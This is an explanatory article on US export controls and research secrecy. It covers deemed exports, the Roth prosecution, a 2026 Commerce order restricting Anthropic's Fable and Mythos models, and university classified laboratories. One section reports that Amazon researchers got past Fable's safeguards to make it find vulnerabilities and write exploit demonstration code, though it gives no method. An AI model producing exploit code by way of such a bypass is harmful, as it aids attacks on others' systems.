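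The reason for the deemed export rule is that foreign nationals can take home what they learn. Other countries mostly deal with this through visas, intelligence work and laws on commercial secrets. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) reported that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export-control groups that required licenses for sharing knowledge inside its borders. It could therefore change or drop the rule without consulting its allies.

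### Working through the rule

A professor or employer can apply the rule by answering four questions in order.

1. Is the technology controlled? The Commerce Department keeps a list of the items that EAR controls. "Technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. Source code can also be covered, but object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, cannot. For arms, the stricter ITAR rules apply instead.
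2. Is the information exempt? The main exemptions are for published information, the results of fundamental research, material taught in ordinary university courses, and the contents of certain patent applications.
3. What is the person's nationality? US citizens and permanent residents (green-card holders) are outside the rule. For anyone else, Commerce looks at the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
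4. Would sending the technology to that country require a license? If so, the laboratory has to get one before sharing it.

The second question causes the most trouble on campuses, because the exemption covers the results of fundamental research but not everything used to produce them. A physicist can tell anyone what an experiment found, but may need a license to explain how a controlled instrument works or to share confidential drawings that a company supplied for the project.

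The regulations define "use" of equipment as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Commerce's licensing officials took the "and" to mean that all six were required, so teaching a student only to operate a machine did not meet the definition.

### A laboratory with five students

Suppose a university laboratory studies how metal parts crack. It cuts its test pieces on a five-axis machine tool, which is on the Commerce list because such tools can also make missile parts. The manufacturer supplied a confidential manual that covers all six activities. For simplicity, assume that sending the manual's contents to China or Iran requires a license and that sending them to Canada or Germany does not.

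| Student | Country that counts | License needed for the full manual? |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen | None | No |
| Indian citizen with a green card | None | No |
| German citizen on a student visa | Germany | No |
| Canadian citizen born in Iran | Canada | No |
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | China | Yes |

All five can run experiments, discuss the findings and put their names on the paper, because the results are exempt. The Chinese student can also learn to operate the machine. The professor needs a license only before giving that student the full manual, and would not need one if the manufacturer had published the manual. The results could lose their exemption if the sponsor had to approve papers, as with the Navy's titanium contract.

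The rule is easy to get around in this laboratory. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee pointed out that two people could each learn three of the six activities and together acquire all the controlled knowledge without a license. It also questioned how much can be learned from a person's citizenship. Someone who grew up in Iran and became British last year is treated the same as someone who left Iran as a baby.

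### Intent, satellites and the 1994 rule

The legal authority for the rule goes back to the Export Administration Act of 1979, but Commerce gave the rule its modern form in 1994. Before then, telling a foreigner something inside the United States counted as an export only if the speaker knew or intended that the information would go abroad. From 1994, sharing the information was enough. This made the rule easier to enforce, since officials no longer had to prove knowledge or intent, but the rule now also covered foreign students and employees who had no plans to leave.

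University space scientists came under much stricter rules in 1999, when the government, on instructions from Congress, moved satellites from the Commerce list to the State Department's arms list. Congress had been investigating whether American satellite companies helped China improve its rockets after failed launches. Researchers who built instruments for scientific satellites now had to follow ITAR when they worked with foreign students and partners, even on missions with no military purpose. In 2002 the State Department eased the rules for universities working with partners in allied countries, and in 2014 the government moved most satellites back to the Commerce list.

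### The inspector general's report

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General argued in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* that the department's rule was too weak. It objected to the official reading of "use", which required all six activities, because hardly anyone performs all six on one machine. Two of the four multilateral control groups defined the term with "or" or with a plain list. Senior officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export rules, agreed at the time that the definition should read "and/or".

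The inspector general also wanted Commerce to consider where people were born. Under this proposal, the Canadian student in the example would need a license for the manual. The State Department already considered earlier nationalities under ITAR.

The inspectors found an actual case of the machine-tool problem at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency. One of its laboratories had a controlled five-axis machine tool and about 45 foreign guest researchers at any time, and it was unclear which of them had access to the tool or its manual. Officials there had assumed that the exemption for fundamental research also covered the equipment. The institute had also begun to screen all its papers for sensitive material before publication, and the inspectors thought this might disqualify its results from the exemption.

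Another finding was that Commerce had approved 78 of 107 license applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals in fiscal years 2000–2003, despite a general policy of refusing exports to those countries. A 1997 legal opinion had concluded that the bans on exports to Iran and Iraq did not apply to their citizens in the United States. BIS also attached conditions to licenses but never visited laboratories to check compliance, because it lacked the staff.

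These were mostly gaps in the rules and their enforcement, not known leaks. The inspectors had good reason to call the reading of "use" artificial, but that reading also kept ordinary laboratory work free of licenses. Research universities responded with "grave concern", according to COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004).

### The proposal that Commerce withdrew

In March 2005 BIS asked for comments on changing "and" to "or" in the definition and on considering more of a person's citizenship history. It received 311 comments. Many commenters argued that the new definition would cover too many routine tasks by foreign students and employees, and that complying would be a large and mostly unnecessary burden. The professor in the example would have needed a license before showing the Chinese student how to switch on and run the machine. A large university would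 have had to find every controlled instrument on campus and check it against the nationality of everyone who used it.

BIS withdrew the changes on May 31, 2006. It decided that a person's chosen citizenship was better evidence of affiliation than their birthplace. It kept the existing definition of "use" and appointed an outside committee to examine the whole rule.

### The advisory committee's alternative

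Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee, whose members came from universities, industry and the government's security agencies. They unanimously recommended replacing the rule. They argued that an adversary could now get most scientific knowledge from another country, so even a perfect American system would not keep it secret.

The licensing figures also suggested that the rule had little reach. Deemed-export applications rose from 706 in fiscal year 2002 to 1,056 in 2007, though they dipped to 707 in 2005. The 846 applications in 2003 made up about 7 percent of all export applications BIS handled. BIS approved between 84 and 92 percent of deemed-export applications each year and returned nearly all the others, usually because they were incomplete or no license was needed. It rejected only 24 in five years. Three companies submitted 54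 percent of recent applications, and most applications came from telecommunications, electronics and high-performance computing. Decisions took an average of 87 days in 2002 and 40 by 2005, excluding time on hold.

The rule may have had an effect even though officials rejected few applications. Most licenses had conditions that limited what the employee could see, and employers may not have applied for people they expected officials to refuse. But hundreds of universities and thousands of technology companies employed foreign scientists, so the concentration of applications among a few employers makes it likely that many laboratories did not know about the rule or had arranged their work to avoid it. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee cited a 2006 government report that only one violation had ever gone to trial. Among all the export cases the committee's members knew about, most involved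 American citizens, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

The committee proposed a sequence of seven questions:

1. Is the person's loyalty tied to a country of concern? Officials would consider birth, past residence and past conduct as well as citizenship. If so, refuse.
2. Is the information classified? If so, refuse in all but exceptional cases.
3. Does it have a truly significant military application? If so, refuse.
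4. Is it readily available abroad? If so, nobody needs a license.
5. Is the work fundamental research? If so, nobody needs a license.
6. Is the organization a "Trusted Entity", with a good record, trained staff and annual audits? If so, it can decide for itself.
7. Would refusing do more harm than good? Officials would weigh the few remaining cases individually.

Like the Corson panel, the committee wanted strict controls on a small number of technologies, and it asked whether other countries already had the technology. It expected that shortening the list of critical technologies would be hard. When the government had earlier asked companies what should be on the list, their suggestions ran to more than 600 pages, because no company would accept that its technology was not critical.

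The members also decided against relying on classification alone, the approach NSDD-189 takes for most fundamental research. They feared that officials would classify too much, and that companies would lose the commercial use of technologies that were sensitive but not secret. They did not want to rely on visas either, since visa officers could rarely judge the importance of new technology.

The loyalty test was the weakest part of the plan. It would have corrected the rule's crude treatment of the two Iranian-born Britons, but someone would have had to infer loyalty from the biographies of thousands of people, with 30 days to object in each case. Twelve business organizations questioned whether the recommendations were practical, according to NFTC (2008), a trade association that signed their letter. The government never adopted the seven questions. The current regulations still use a person's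 most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of a professor for sharing technology with students came the following year, under ITAR. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, was an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas. A small company in Knoxville had an Air Force contract to use plasma devices to control airflow over the wings of military drones, and Roth worked on the project with graduate students, including one Chinese and one Iranian.

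Prosecutors charged Roth with giving the two students access to controlled technical data without a license and with taking data on a trip to China in 2006. They did not have to show that either student had passed anything on. A university export-control officer had told Roth that the project was restricted. A jury convicted him in September 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, holding that the government had to prove Roth knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data were on the arms list.

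Roth's students were doing ordinary graduate laboratory work in engineering, but the contract was for a military product and restricted who could see the data. The case therefore did not narrow the exemption for fundamental research, though it gave professors a strong reason to check their contracts for such restrictions. Because the students learned by taking part, the case also concerned the kind of know-how that had worried the intelligence agencies in 1982.

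### The 2025 rule on model weights

AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and some of them can copy a model's weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration put certain weights on the Commerce list for the first time, as part of a worldwide licensing system usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Weights that anyone could download were exempt, like other published information. The rule also exempted certain employees, so companies did not need licenses to give much of their research staff access.

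Extending the deemed-export rule to model weights was fairly natural, because weights are information and a company knows which of its employees can reach them. But a threshold based on computing measures roughly how much a model cost to train, and may not reflect how dangerous the model is as training methods improve.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it and noted that the government had never enforced it. The rescission also removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

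### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce.

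Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model, "including deemed export", to any foreign person anywhere, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

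The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for something the published rules had allowed. It takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, these letters often came before a broader public rule. A private letter makes sense when officials need to stop a shipment quickly without alerting the buyer, but less so for a product with a huge number of users, who learned of the restriction when the service stopped.

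### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The government's account came partly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable. The partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides.

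Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler attributed such assessments to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If so, the capability in Amazon's report would fail the Corson panel's fourth criterion, because an adversary already had another source for it.

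Officials may still have been right to worry. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable was the same model behind a set of filters. A small hole in the filters could be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic answered that outside testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. These were the company's own tests and summaries, and it had a strong interest in getting the model back on sale. But other laboratories could easily check whether older models reproduced Amazon's results, and the government published no evidence that older models could not. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

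Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. Officials also reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. However, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month at the government's request. This suggests the administration was worried about more than one company, even if it treated them differently.

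Nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the model, whatever the danger was. Under the letter, an American criminal who knew the bypass would have kept access, while a Canadian hospital using the model to find flaws in its own software would have lost it. The professor in the laboratory example can check five students' passports, but Anthropic could not check its customers', so a rule meant to exclude foreigners also excluded Americans.

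### Whether access to a model is an export

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority to issue the order. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, and the bill would have been largely unnecessary if the rules already covered such access.

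Commerce could argue that a model's output reveals more than the output of ordinary software. In "distillation", a rival sends a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review rejected the argument because the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

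Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument, that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a listed cyberattack tool, that answer could be information "necessary" to develop a controlled item, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. But this would justify restricting only dangerous answers. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, so a foreign user needed a license even to get help with a cover letter.

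The government had a stronger case for applying the order to Anthropic employees who could access the weights, since giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. But this could still have been self-defeating. Rozenshtein warned that the order might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards, and that a lasting control would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

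The letter's legal grounds also did not closely fit the order. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that this law requires, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and said that is-informed letters do not require such a review.

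On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that federal law protects the exchange of informational materials. The second argument recalls the encryption cases over whether code is speech.

### How the order ended

Commerce began to retreat three days after the lawsuit. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license, after finding suitable safeguards in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The exemption covered foreign employees of Anthropic and those organizations, but the public version, Fable, stayed offline. Officials were now choosing users by employer, much as the 2007 committee had proposed with its Trusted Entities.

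Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

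Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before releasing a model. The threat could work even if a court would eventually reject the legal theory, because a company loses customers from the first day its product is unavailable.

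In November 2026 BIS published a rule to address a related problem, Chinese companies renting American AI chips in foreign data centers. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies to exporting or transferring the chips, which the export rules already covered, and does not depend on their users' citizenship. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS gave the public 60 days to comment.

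## Keeping classified work off campus

A university that accepts classified research has to bar everyone without a clearance from that work, including most of its own American students. By 1982, according to the National Academies panel, most universities would not do classified work at all, and some would do it only in off-campus facilities. As recently as the 1960s, several leading universities ran large secret laboratories, and many gave them up during the protests against the Vietnam War.

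### The arguments on each side

Secrecy is especially hard on graduate students, who need to publish their theses to start a career. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles, had a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s, according to *In the Public Interest* (2002), a report by an MIT faculty committee. The committee warned that where professors did secret work, officials might classify a student's thesis in the same area partway through or when it was finished, even if the project began as unclassified.

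Colleagues also cannot check classified results. A department would have to decide on promotions without reading the candidate's classified work, and its head would need a clearance to supervise that work. The restrictions can also spread to open research, because the government may have to review an unclassified paper before publication if one author also does secret work.

The committee thought public service was the only good reason to accept classified research. Universities attract talented people and are good at developing new fields. Secret programs can decline in quality without scrutiny from qualified outsiders, and scientists need access to secrets to give informed advice on weapons. Even members of an unclassified National Research Council study of the nuclear test ban treaty had to see classified material. But professors can advise the government without a secret laboratory on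 campus. The committee estimated that as many as 75 MIT professors held clearances, most of them through outside organizations.

Others defended classified research as a matter of academic freedom. In 1966, the Stanford engineer Frederick Terman argued that this freedom included a professor's right to do secret work. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), a Stanford faculty committee spent a year surveying classified projects and found little evidence that they had damaged academic values. The committee thought barring students from such projects would be paternalistic. However, only about a third of the students in Stanford's electronics laboratories had clearances.

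### MIT and the Draper Laboratory

MIT moved some of its secret research off campus in the early 1950s, when it built Lincoln Laboratory near an airfield in Bedford, Massachusetts, to work on air defense. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. Time's *Universities* reported in the fall of 1969 that MIT received $108 million from the Pentagon in a year, more than any other university, but that only $17 million of it paid for research on campus. The Lincoln and Instrumentation laboratories accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969.

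The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) reproduces a statement, signed by 50 senior professors in December 1968, that warned about the misuse of science. On March 4, 1969, faculty and students stopped research for a day to discuss the subject. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, then appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of the management school, to review the two laboratories.

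The Pounds panel wanted MIT to keep both laboratories but have them take on more civilian projects, classify less and work more closely with students, while a standing committee reviewed their programs. In October the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try this plan.

The plan was difficult to carry out. The panel agreed that Poseidon did not belong at a university but split over research on vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most members thought such aircraft could carry passengers between cities. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a critic of the war, expected governments to use them to put down rebellions. Replacing the military money would also be hard. The Instrumentation Laboratory received about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, half its budget, The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported. Johnson was not sure that MIT could find enough money for the change and said it might otherwise have to cut its ties with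 the laboratories, according to another story in The Harvard Crimson (1969).

That fall the executive committee of MIT's governing board barred new work on systems intended for deployment as weapons. In November, 375 protesters blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours before police dispersed them. On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT could not keep running the laboratory under the restriction. MIT would keep Lincoln Laboratory, whose research an MIT vice president described as "not so close to the hardware" (The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*). The Instrumentation Laboratory, renamed for Draper, became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973.

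Johnson announced in 1969 that MIT would not renew the Polaris and Poseidon contract, but the laboratory went on to design guidance for the Navy's later Trident missiles. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's official history, describes an unbroken relationship with the Navy of more than 40 years. The separation satisfied people who thought weapons research did not belong at a university, but not the radicals who wanted the research to end.

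### Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute

Stanford had secret research both in its campus electronics laboratories and at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit it had founded in 1946 to do contract research for industry. SRI lost money until it turned to military work. By 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million. SRI's projects included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia.

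On April 9, 1969, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where Stanford did most of its classified research, and stayed for nine days. They set up a child care center and used the laboratory's print shop to publish accounts of its work. Stanford's president ended the sit-in by threatening to suspend the students. On April 24 the faculty senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research from campus. The dean of engineering, hoping to head off harsher rules, had already said his school would stop accepting classified research.

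About $2 million worth of classified contracts no longer qualified. One of the electronics laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Six others went into business for themselves. At least some of the classified work moved a few miles away, though some may have ended or continued in unclassified form.

A majority of a joint faculty-student committee wanted Stanford to let SRI buy its independence on condition that it give up "morally offensive" research such as chemical weapons. A minority wanted the university to take control of SRI and redirect its work. The trustees rejected both plans in May 1969 and chose to separate from SRI without restricting its research, because they believed controls would cripple a good laboratory. Under the terms announced in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross revenue each year, or about $580,000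 at its 1969 revenue, up to a total of $25 million.

### Michigan and Willow Run

The University of Michigan tried from the start to keep its secret research at a distance. In 1946 it opened the Willow Run Laboratories about 15 miles from Ann Arbor, in a former bomber factory it had bought from the federal government for $1. One contract, for battlefield surveillance, had brought in $28 million by 1963, according to Rohde's *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs* (2026).

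The distance protected the campus from secrecy but made the laboratories hard to justify as part of a university. Willow Run researchers could not join the faculty at first, and few professors were interested in their work. Morale was low and turnover was high. In the 1950s a faculty committee could not agree on any basic reason for the university to be involved, but decided that the money was too good to give up. It recommended closer ties, and the university set aside $250,000 from the surveillance contract for grants to professors. Psychologists and philosophers then began describing their research as useful for combat surveillance.

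In 1968 the faculty senate and the regents, who govern the university, barred research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people. They also barred contracts that required outside approval to publish, unless the research would make a significant contribution to knowledge. In 1972 the regents voted to cut ties with the laboratories. The laboratories became the nonprofit Environmental Research Institute of Michigan in January 1973.

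The new institute's president said that its research budget had risen from $7.2 million in the last year at the university to $9.5 million, according to *Willow Run War Labs Seek County Aid*, an article from about 1974 in the Ann Arbor Sun, an alternative newspaper. More than half the money still came from classified military contracts. The president also estimated that 50 to 100 graduate students, most of them from Michigan, worked there as consultants. The newspaper strongly opposed the institute, but its president had no obvious reason to exaggerate the university's involvement.

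Rohde argues that the break harmed neither the university's scholarship nor national security. The claim about scholarship is plausible, since few professors had wanted the work. Even if national security did not suffer, this does not show that the country could have done without the laboratories, because their military research continued under another name.

### What happened to the work under each arrangement

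| Arrangement | Example | Classified work | What the university gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on campus | Stanford's electronics laboratories, from 1969 | Some moved to SRI | Contracts and some researchers |
| Off-campus laboratory | MIT's Lincoln Laboratory | Continued under MIT's management | Open access to much of the laboratory's research |
| Separate corporation | Draper, SRI and Willow Run | Continued at Draper and Willow Run | Control over projects, and much of its research budget |
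| Case-by-case review | MIT's campus, from 1975 | No projects approved by 2002 | The classified projects it might have accepted |

Turning a laboratory into a separate corporation costs a university the most money. If $27 million was half the Instrumentation Laboratory's budget, MIT gave up a laboratory whose budget equaled nearly a third of MIT's total research spending. The academic loss was smaller, because students could still work there. In 2002 Draper supported 50 to 60 MIT graduate students and gave universities about $2 million a year for research, most of it to MIT. Selling a laboratory could also be difficult. When Cornell tried to sell its aeronautical laboratory to a private company, New York's attorney general sued to stop the sale.

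A university that does classified work at an off-campus laboratory keeps the money and some influence, but the laboratory's restrictions can still affect research on campus. Lincoln's contract requires government approval to release any information, even if it is unclassified. The 2002 committee warned that a professor who worked with Lincoln's staff might therefore have to submit papers to the Pentagon, even if Lincoln had not paid for the professor's research.

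How much case-by-case review restricts research depends on who decides and how strict the standard is. MIT's 1975 policy let the provost, its chief academic officer, approve classified projects on campus, but by 2002 no provost had approved one. At the University of Kansas, which bars research intended to kill or incapacitate people, Roberts, the vice provost for research, complained of spending too long reviewing a proposal called "The KILL Missile System". Roberts thought the university's policy might be the most convoluted of any.

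These examples do not show how much secret research would have continued on campuses without the bans, because military funding was changing for other reasons. One was the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military connection. But the Draper and Willow Run cases show that cutting a laboratory's ties to a university does not necessarily reduce its military work.

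### The policies that remain

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, MIT asked the faculty committee whether the country's needs justified secret research on campus. The committee recommended a firmer ban, with no classified research or documents on campus and no thesis that required a clearance. Professors who needed access could use Lincoln, Draper or another outside facility, and MIT would hold their clearances. In an emergency, MIT could briefly lend specialized facilities for work such as analyzing biological samples, but not for research.

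Stanford University's 1969 rule, *Openness in Research*, is also still in force and was last revised in 2016. It prohibits secrecy, including limits on publication, with certain exceptions. *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* applies the same principle to export controls. Under it, the university will not accept controlled information for fundamental research if the resulting limits would put a foreign member of the group at a disadvantage.

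Many policies restrict only what happens on campus. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers join projects that use classified information as long as they keep that information off campus, though any related work on campus must remain open. Arizona State University exempts off-campus research from its policy.

Michigan may soon return to something like Willow Run. In 2024 it announced a $1.25 billion computing center with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The university plans to build it in nearby Ypsilanti Township and must secure $850 million of the cost. Los Alamos would use 85 percent of the space, mostly for research on the nuclear stockpile, and Michigan researchers would use the rest. University officials say the center will help with problems such as drug discovery and extreme weather. Rohde, a Michigan professor critical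 of the plan, points out that the university had officials with security clearances to review Willow Run's contracts but will probably not know what Los Alamos is doing in its part of the center.

### How the bans supported the federal rule

The bans came more than a decade before NSDD-189, and protesters took up the cause mainly because of Vietnam. But the bans made it easier for the government to rely on classification. Agencies decide whether to classify a project before they make an award, so an official who wants scientists from a university with a ban has a reason to leave the project unclassified. If the official thinks secrecy matters more, he or she can send the work to a laboratory like Lincoln or Draper, where it is often still within reach of professors who know the subject.

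The bans probably also helped the universities resist the Pentagon's 1984 plan for "sensitive" research. Stanford and MIT had already given up large military laboratories, so officials had reason to believe the two universities' threat to refuse the work. Richard DeLauer's opposition to the plan inside the Pentagon also helped.

A ban on classified research does not by itself prevent restrictions on unclassified work. MIT had to refuse those restrictions separately, and by 2002 it had rejected every contract clause that would have let the government review results for "sensitive" information. The 2002 committee also knew of cases in which officials had classified the results of open research afterward, affecting students' theses, but it called these cases extraordinary.

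The choice between open and classified research is also easier in fields that already have a suitable laboratory off campus. Lincoln specialized in radar and electronics. The Boston area had no similar center for secret biology, though the committee imagined one. Officials who wanted to classify a biologist's work would have had to find a suitably equipped laboratory and persuade the biologist to go there.

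## Placing classified work in company laboratories

Officials who wanted secret research done could usually find a company to do it. Companies already kept trade secrets, and most of their engineers did not need to publish to win promotion. However, a company with civilian customers had to keep its secret and commercial work apart, and it could lose the right to sell an invention that officials classified.

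### Preparing a company for secret work

By the 1950s the Pentagon had a standard procedure for its contractors.

| Step | Who decided | What it cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | The government, once an agency or another contractor needed the company for secret work | Safes, guards, a security officer, inspections, and clearances for top managers |
| The contract's list of what was classified | The agency that awarded the contract | The freedom to publish or sell anything on the list |
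| Staff clearances | The government, from names the company put forward | Time spent waiting, and the loss of anyone refused |
| Separation from commercial projects | The company, subject to inspection | Duplicate rooms and equipment, and less contact among engineers |

The government paid for background investigations, and the company paid for guards and safes, though it could often charge part of that cost to its military contracts.

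The list of classified details largely determined whether the work could have civilian uses. If the Air Force listed a radar's range and frequencies but not the design of its power supply, engineers could use that design in a commercial product, but they generally still needed permission to publish unclassified details of the contract. Know-how was harder to confine, because an engineer who learned a better way to solder on a missile project could use it on a radio the next year, as long as the method was not on the list.

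In the 1950s, an engineer had little recourse if the government denied him a security clearance. William Greene, an executive at an aviation company, lost his job in 1953 after the Navy withdrew his clearance, partly because of statements from informants he never got to question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower set up a new one in 1960 that gave employees a hearing and, in most cases, a chance to question witnesses.

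### Bell Laboratories and the transistor

Bell Laboratories was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. In December 1947 its physicists built the first transistor, a device that switches and amplifies electric current. Bell had paid for the work with its own money, so the armed services had no contract that allowed them to classify it, though the government could have ordered the patents kept secret.

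Bell showed the transistor to military officers about a week before announcing it. The officers could have pressed for secrecy, but they let Bell hold a press conference on June 30, 1948, the date given in the Computer History Museum's *1947*. The patent office published the two main patents in 1950 and 1951. After that, only the manufacturing methods were worth protecting. The services wanted Bell to guard those methods, but they also wanted several companies to make transistors, so Bell would have to teach the methods to those companies.

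Bell first held a briefing for military users, which brought nearly 300 guests to its New Jersey laboratory from September 17 to 21, 1951, according to Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951). Bell had asked the services to nominate their people and contractors whose work would benefit. The trade publication EEJournal reports that Bell admitted only US citizens and people the military had specifically cleared. The guests learned what transistors could do but not how to build them. A Hughes Aircraft engineer who attended recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell saved its "deepest secrets" for companies that bought a patent license.

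A license required an advance payment of $25,000, which Bell credited against later royalties. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies that had paid came for nine days of teaching, including a visit to the transistor factory of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary (Computer History Museum's *1952*). Bell's own history counts 14 foreign companies among the 40, but EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* points out that another list has only 34 companies in all. The early licensees included Philips of the Netherlands and Siemens & Halske of West Germany. Seven months before the April sessions, in 1951, a Dutch engineer would have needed military clearance to hear about transistors.

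Bell then published a thorough account of how to make transistors, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". It included a powerful method of purifying germanium, the material in early transistors, that Bell had kept to itself for almost two years. The secrecy probably delayed civilian manufacturers, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to military wishes and how much to Bell's interest in staying ahead.

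The transistor was a weaker example of openness than the Corson panel suggested. Bell published the science freely but sold the manufacturing know-how, and only after briefing the military.

### The laser race

In 1957 Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, and Gordon Gould, a graduate student there, each worked out how one might build a laser. Townes and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories published their analysis in December 1958. Gould took his ideas to TRG, a small military contractor.

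TRG asked the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000. ARPA, which was interested in beam weapons among other uses, awarded $999,000 for a secret program, according to Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988). The secrecy was odd, because Townes and Schawlow had already published the principle, Gould's proposal did not mention weapons, and ARPA had sent it to reviewers unclassified. Hecht's *The First Time the Laser Was Classified* traces the decision to a 1959 argument between ARPA and Bell Laboratories, and concludes that it delayed both organizations' projects.

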